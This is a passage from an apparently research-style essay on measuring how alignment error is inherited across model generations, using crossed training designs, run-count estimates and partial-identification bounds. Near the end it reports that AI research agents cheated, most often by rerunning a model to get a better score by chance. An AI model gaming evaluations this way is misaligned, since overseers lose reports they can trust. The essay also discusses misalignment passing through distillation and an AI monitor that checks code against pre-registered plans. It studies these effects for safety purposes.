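Limiting how much the map can change between generations helps to identify it. If the slope changes by at most 0.05 per generation, the intercept changes by at most 0.5, and there is no noise, the latest recipe must contract inherited error. But this conclusion no longer follows if we double both limits or allow one point of noise. With the doubled limits, the slopes could be 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with intercepts of −4, −3 and −2.6, so the latest recipe would amplify inherited error. Few developers could confidently say that a new recipe changed the slope by less than 0.05 rather than by 0.1.

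We can narrow the range further by ruling out negative intercepts. Alignment error can't be negative, so the intercept can't be either if the straight line holds down to a predecessor with zero error. Without noise, the latest slope is then at most 9.5/11 = 0.86. By the same argument, every recipe that reduces alignment error must have a slope below 1.

This powerful result depends on an assumption that is stronger than it looks. We have observed only predecessors with errors between 11 and 20, and the map could be curved below that range. Safety training might remove a fixed number of points of error from a badly misaligned model but far fewer from a good one, which has less error to remove. Near an error of 11, such a map could look like a line with a slope of 1.2 and an intercept of −3.7, even though no successor ever has a negative error.

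Economists also rely on assumptions of this kind. A typical monthly model of the sort Sims and Zha discuss has six variables and 13 months of past values, so it has 468 coefficients in each regime. A regime that lasts three years supplies only 216 data points. Sims and Zha therefore scale all 13 monthly coefficients for a given variable in a given equation by the same factor, so only 36 changes have to be estimated instead of 468.

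Cogley and Sargent excluded every path on which the economy would become explosive at some date. They argued that a central bank that dislikes volatile inflation would not choose a policy that made its variance infinite. When QuantEcon refitted the model, at most about 21% of the coefficient paths would have satisfied this restriction had it not been imposed. A similar argument about AI would be that developers who dislike misalignment would never choose a recipe that compounds it. Like Andrews and Li's upper limit on the slope, this argument would rule out the danger by assumption. It would also require developers to recognise such a recipe in advance.

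An optimist can also use information from other model families. Suppose their slopes average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their intercepts average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and the two vary independently. If only the last transition used the new recipe, we can combine these figures with the equation $a + 11b = 9.5$. Assuming normal distributions and no noise, the estimated slope is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so a slope above 1 is very unlikely.

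The answer depends on what we believe about the other families. If their standard deviations are 0.5 for the slope and 5 for the intercept, the chance that the new slope exceeds 1 rises to about 7%. If the original standard deviations are right but the average intercept is 2 instead of 4, the estimated slope becomes 0.60. If we know nothing about the new recipe's intercept, the fall from 11 to 9.5 adds no information about its slope, so the estimated slope stays at the other families' average.

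## Experiments and assumptions that would identify the map

When a recipe has made only one model, a developer can find its slope and intercept by running the same recipe on a different predecessor, without waiting for another generation.

### The crossed design

Suppose two predecessors have known errors of 10 and 30, and a recipe turns them into successors with average errors of 9 and 19. A difference of 20 points has become a difference of 10, so

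$$b = \frac{19-9}{30-10} = 0.5, \qquad a = 9 - 0.5 \times 10 = 4$$

and the fixed point is 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8. This is the map for that recipe alone. It requires no time series and no assumption about how earlier recipes behaved.

In a crossed design, the developer runs every recipe on every predecessor, with several training runs for each combination. If a second recipe turns the same predecessors into successors at 13 and 17, its slope is 0.2, its intercept is 11 and its fixed point is about 14. It does worse than the first recipe with the good predecessor and better with the bad one. Comparing the recipes on only one predecessor would not show this.

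Two predecessors aren't enough to test whether the map is straight. If it is, a third predecessor with an error of 20 should have successors that average 14 under the first recipe. A clear departure from 14 would mean the map bends. Real maps can do this, as König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* when they trained students from teachers at five levels of misalignment. In one model family, students inherited almost nothing until the teacher was badly misaligned, while in the other, the share they inherited grew throughout the range.

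The closest thing to a crossed design so far comes from Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*. They made a version of a Qwen3-32B model that was more willing to accept harm to people in return for meeting a business goal. This version and the unmodified model answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, and smaller student models trained on their correct answers. Some students then had further training. The unmodified teacher made the harmful choice in 49.4% of test scenarios and the harm-accepting teacher in 75.1%, so dividing the gap between their students by 25.7 points gives a slope. (The slopes are not in the paper.)

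| Student | Further training | Harmful choices after unmodified teacher (%) | Harmful choices after harm-accepting teacher (%) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 55.3 | 72.0 | 0.65 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | General preference training | 27.5 | 34.5 | 0.27 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Supervised safety training | 92.4 | 95.9 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 54.4 | 69.0 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General preference training | 47.9 | 60.7 | 0.50 |
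| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised safety training | 97.0 | 96.5 | −0.02 |

Preference training more than halved the slope for Granite but barely changed it for Qwen2.5. Supervised safety training nearly removed inheritance, but only because it backfired and made almost every choice harmful regardless of the previous teacher. The low slope is therefore not evidence of safety, because the intercept was so high.

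Tang and Yen also lowered the slope directly by leaving out of training the roughly 2% of tokens on which the harm-accepting teacher and a harm-avoiding one would have chosen differently. Across the 31 points between those teachers, the slope fell from 0.75 to 0.30 for Granite and from 0.88 to 0.62 for Qwen2.5. Leaving out the same number of random tokens had little effect.

The harm-avoiding teacher provides a third point, which for Qwen2.5 doesn't fit a straight line. That teacher made only 5.7 points fewer harmful choices than the unmodified one, but its student made 13.2 points fewer, a slope of 2.3. The map may be curved, the teachers may pass on something this test doesn't detect in them, or one student's result may reflect chance in its training run. Tang and Yen's significance tests compare students scenario by scenario, so they can't rule out chance in training.

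A developer could guard against the second possibility by using, at each level of error, several predecessors that were made misaligned in different ways. Askin and colleagues found that the teacher determines which tasks misalignment spreads to, while the data control how much of it the student inherits. Two predecessors that both score 30 may therefore have quite different successors.

### How many runs it takes

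Let $n$ be the number of runs per predecessor, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the process noise, and $D$ the gap between the predecessors' errors. The standard error of the slope is

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}{D}$$

With noise of 4 points, a gap of 20 and n runs per predecessor, the slope's standard error is 0.28/√n. A 95% margin is about two standard errors, so a single run per predecessor gives a margin of 0.57, too wide to distinguish a slope of 0.5 from a slope of 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 32 runs per predecessor, or 64 for the recipe. In the example, those runs would also determine the intercept to within about 2 points and the fixed point to within about 3.

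Widening the gap between predecessors is the improvement that takes the least compute. With predecessors 40 points apart, 8 runs each would give the same margin. However, the estimate would rely more on the map being linear, because it would have to be linear over a longer range.

Showing that two recipes have different slopes can take far fewer runs than measuring either slope precisely. An 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. If the true slopes differ by 0.5, that takes about 5 runs per combination, or 20 in total. If they differ by 0.2, it takes about 31 per combination, or 125 in total.

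These totals depend on the assumed 4 points of noise, but other work suggests that they are realistic. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimated that it would need about 11 training seeds per condition to confirm an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. In its experiments on a 35-billion-parameter model, changing the seed mattered more than any change of data or recipe.

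Few projects can afford to train each model from several seeds. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of alignment training inserted between pretraining and post-training, used one seed for most conditions because extra runs cost too much. *SHARD* (2026), on training models to be both safe and helpful, generated new answers from the same trained models because retraining each one from several seeds was too expensive. The paper acknowledges that this measures only the randomness in the answers.

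### Why more test questions are not enough

Suppose a successor has a true error rate of 15%. A test with 200 independent questions measures it with a standard error of 2.5 points, and one with 2,000 questions reduces that to 0.8. Neither test reduces the 4 points of process noise, because every question goes to the same trained model. If an unlucky training run raised that model's error rate, a longer test would only measure the raised rate more precisely.

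With 200 questions per model, estimating the slope to within 0.1 takes about 45 runs per predecessor. That falls to 33 with 2,000 questions and only to 32 with unlimited questions. Kaplan found a similar imbalance when measuring traits from models' internal activations. Changing the test prompts moved the readings by 1% to 3% of the full effect of harmful training, while changing the training seed moved some of them by about 20%.

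Long tests are more useful for the predecessors than for their successors, because any error in measuring the gap between the predecessors affects every estimate of the slope. With 200 questions per predecessor, the 20-point gap has a standard error of almost 4 points, and adding successor runs would not reduce it. With 5,000 questions per predecessor, the standard error is 0.8 points.

### Random assignment, reversed order and bridge models

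Random assignment lets chance decide which recipe each predecessor gets, so the choice no longer depends on the last model's faults.

In the earlier case, safety effort always equalled the predecessor's error. Suppose the developer instead randomly assigns successors of a predecessor with error 10 to receive either no safety training or 10 units of it, and their errors average 13 and 9 respectively. Each unit then removes 0.4 points of error. If successors of a predecessor with error 30 average 31 without safety training, the slope with safety effort held fixed is (31 − 13)/20 = 0.9. The slope estimated from the history alone would have been 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

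Randomising the order of the runs also helps, because it stops a change in software or hardware from coinciding with a change of recipe.

Running two chains at the same time, one with recipe A and then B and the other with B and then A, separates a recipe's effect from the effect of its position in the sequence. In a real history, the newer recipe always comes later, when the web may contain more AI-written text and the graders may have changed.

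Reversing the order of A and B also tests whether one number is enough to describe alignment error. Suppose A has a slope of 0.5 and B a slope of 0.8. Two lines that start 20 points apart should end 8 points apart in either order, because the slopes multiply to 0.4. If the final gaps differ by more than noise can explain, either the maps are curved or the error has several parts. In the earlier example with deception and sycophancy, A followed by B multiplied inherited sycophancy by four, while B followed by A would erase it.

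A bridge model is a new run of an old recipe on a new predecessor. It shows whether a rise in error came from the new recipe or from a worse predecessor. In the earlier example, two recipes had slopes of 0.2 and different intercepts, but the pooled line had a slope of 0.80. The old recipe had been run only on a predecessor with an error of 10. If the developer reruns it on the later model, which has an error of 29.2, the pooled line predicts a successor error of about 31, while the old recipe's true map gives 13.8. Because this gap of 17 points is much larger than the 4 points of noise, one bridge model would probably be enough to distinguish the two maps. It would also provide a second point for the old recipe, and with it the slope: (13.8 − 10)/(29.2 − 10) = 0.2.

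### Bounds when experiments are too expensive

A developer who can't afford new runs can still report a range of possible maps, as calculated earlier from limits on how far the slope and intercept can move. Economists call this partial identification, and Charles Manski developed much of it. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes its use in studies of how capital punishment and handgun laws affect crime. Researchers often assume that the crime rate would have stayed the same without the new law. Manski and John Pepper assumed instead that it would have changed by at most some amount δ, which gives a range of possible effects rather than a single estimate.

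For a succession map, one past experiment can anchor the range. Suppose it has shown that the last recipe had a slope of 0.5. The next recipe has made one model, with an error of 12, from a predecessor with an error of 10. If the slope changed by at most δ, and for now we ignore noise, the possible maps are:

| δ | Slope | Intercept | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 6 to 8 | 13.3 to 15 |
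| 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 5 to 9 | 12.9 to 16.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 3 to 11 | 12.2 to 30 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 2 to 12 | 12 to no limit |

The range of slopes comes entirely from the assumption, but noise widens the ranges in the other two columns. If chance could have moved the new model's error by 4 points either way, the fixed point could be anywhere from 5 to 25 with δ = 0.1.

It is often more useful to ask how large δ can get before a conclusion fails. *Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2024) raises this question about the effects of policies. Here, the conclusion that inherited error shrinks holds for any δ below 0.5.

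The limit applies to each generation, so the range of possible slopes grows with every new recipe. With δ = 0.1, the slope could reach 1 by the fifth recipe after the experiment, or by the fourth if the experiment had a margin of 0.1. The result for one recipe therefore goes out of date, and δ determines how soon the developer has to repeat the experiment.

We can also sometimes tell when assumptions of this kind are wrong. Suppose the old intercept was 4 and we assume it changed by at most 2. The new intercept is then between 2 and 6, which requires a slope between 0.6 and 1. If we also assumed that the slope changed by at most 0.05, no map would fit, so at least one of the two limits must be wrong.

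Choosing δ is the hard part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the credibility of such a limit depends on the context, so evidence about similar recipe changes should count for more than a general rule. In Tang and Yen's results, adding preference training changed the slope by 0.07 for the Qwen2.5 student and 0.37 for the Granite student, so a limit of 0.1 would have held for the first but been far too low for the second.

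Dominitz and Manski propose grading the possibilities, with more confidence in the ranges that come from larger values of δ, instead of setting a single cutoff. They also discuss ways to act on a range without assigning probabilities to it, such as minimax regret, which means choosing the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice. Suppose a developer can either remove 5 points of error from the current model or improve the next recipe enough to lower its intercept by 3. With slopes between 0.3 and 0.7, the repair would reduce the next generation's error by 1.5 to 3.5 points. The repair could do up to 1.5 points worse than the recipe change, while the recipe change could do at most 0.5 points worse than the repair, so a developer using minimax regret would change the recipe.

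### Whether small chains carry over to frontier models

The main objection to these experiments is that developers can afford many runs only with small models, whose maps may not resemble those of frontier models. Good evidence supports this objection. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its safety, and *aiXamine* (2026) suggests that models below a certain size may be unable to learn complex safety behaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a reversal in how misalignment varies with size among models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but leaves open whether this reversal extends to frontier models. Roe and colleagues also leave open whether the results from their own chains extend to frontier models.

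Frontier training also differs in more than size. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found that its method's benefits were less robust under conditions it describes as likely in frontier training, where small amounts of conflicting data later on could override what the model had learned. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision. The agents worked with models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. One of the best methods they found improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points in Anthropic's production system, which was within the noise. The researchers suspected that they had adapted the method poorly.

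Other results have carried over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods that reduced ten alignment failures in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, but these models are still well short of the frontier, and a method that still reduces error in a larger model may have a different slope there.

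Small chains can be useful even if they don't predict a frontier slope. One well-replicated pair of recipes with different slopes refutes the general claim that a change of recipe never alters the map. A developer who still wants to assume a constant map for frontier models then has to explain why the difference would disappear with size. But two recipes with the same slope in small models could still have different slopes in large ones, and a small chain can't show that a particular change to a frontier recipe mattered.

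A developer can test the extrapolation by repeating the crossed design at several sizes, then training a few large models as a check. Suppose the slopes estimated from small models are 0.3 for one recipe and 0.8 for another. Successors of predecessors 20 points apart should then differ by 6 points under the first recipe and 16 under the second. If the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 4 points, two large runs per predecessor would measure the gap with a standard error of 4 points, which is small enough to give a useful indication of which slope is closer.

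For post-training, the crossed design may be affordable even close to the frontier. Yueh-Han and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. Measuring one slope to within 0.1 would take a similar number of runs if the noise is about 4 points. Testing recipes that change pretraining would cost far more.

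### What developers would have to disclose

Chang and colleagues could compare repeated runs of many data recipes because an earlier project had released its models, code and data. For outsiders to estimate a succession map for a commercial family, its developer would have to record and share much more than a score for each release:

| Record | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|
| Which models supplied weights, data, grades or code | To identify the real predecessor or predecessors |
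| Data mix, architecture, training stages, settings and seeds | To repeat a recipe or build a bridge model |
| Every completed run, including unreleased ones | To estimate process noise and correct for selection |
| Scores before and after repairs | To separate inheritance from correction |
| Why the recipe changed, and when the decision was made | To see whether the last model's error influenced it |
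| Test questions, individual answers, grader and reasoning settings | To put all generations on one scale |

Unreleased runs can bias the estimated map. If a developer trains five candidates with 4 points of process noise and releases the best, its error will be about 4.7 points below the recipe's average. If the developer then trains only one candidate for the next release, the intercept will appear to rise by 4.7 points even though the recipe hasn't changed. AI agents that do research can add to the problem. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Yueh-Han and colleagues confirmed, an agent had rerun the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

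Their system also offers an example of how to keep records. Before each training run, the agent had to describe its objective, data and settings in a short paper, which the system froze before anyone saw the results. A separate AI monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description or the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run.

Developers should also keep old models available so that testers can score predecessors and successors side by side. Kaplan's scores for one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is enough to distort a slope estimated from a short history.

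A developer that won't reveal its recipe can still run the crossed design privately and publish the predecessors' errors, the successors' average errors, the number of runs and the spread across runs. Outsiders could use those figures to calculate the slope, the intercept and their margins of error. They would still need an independent auditor to confirm that the developer had reported every run.
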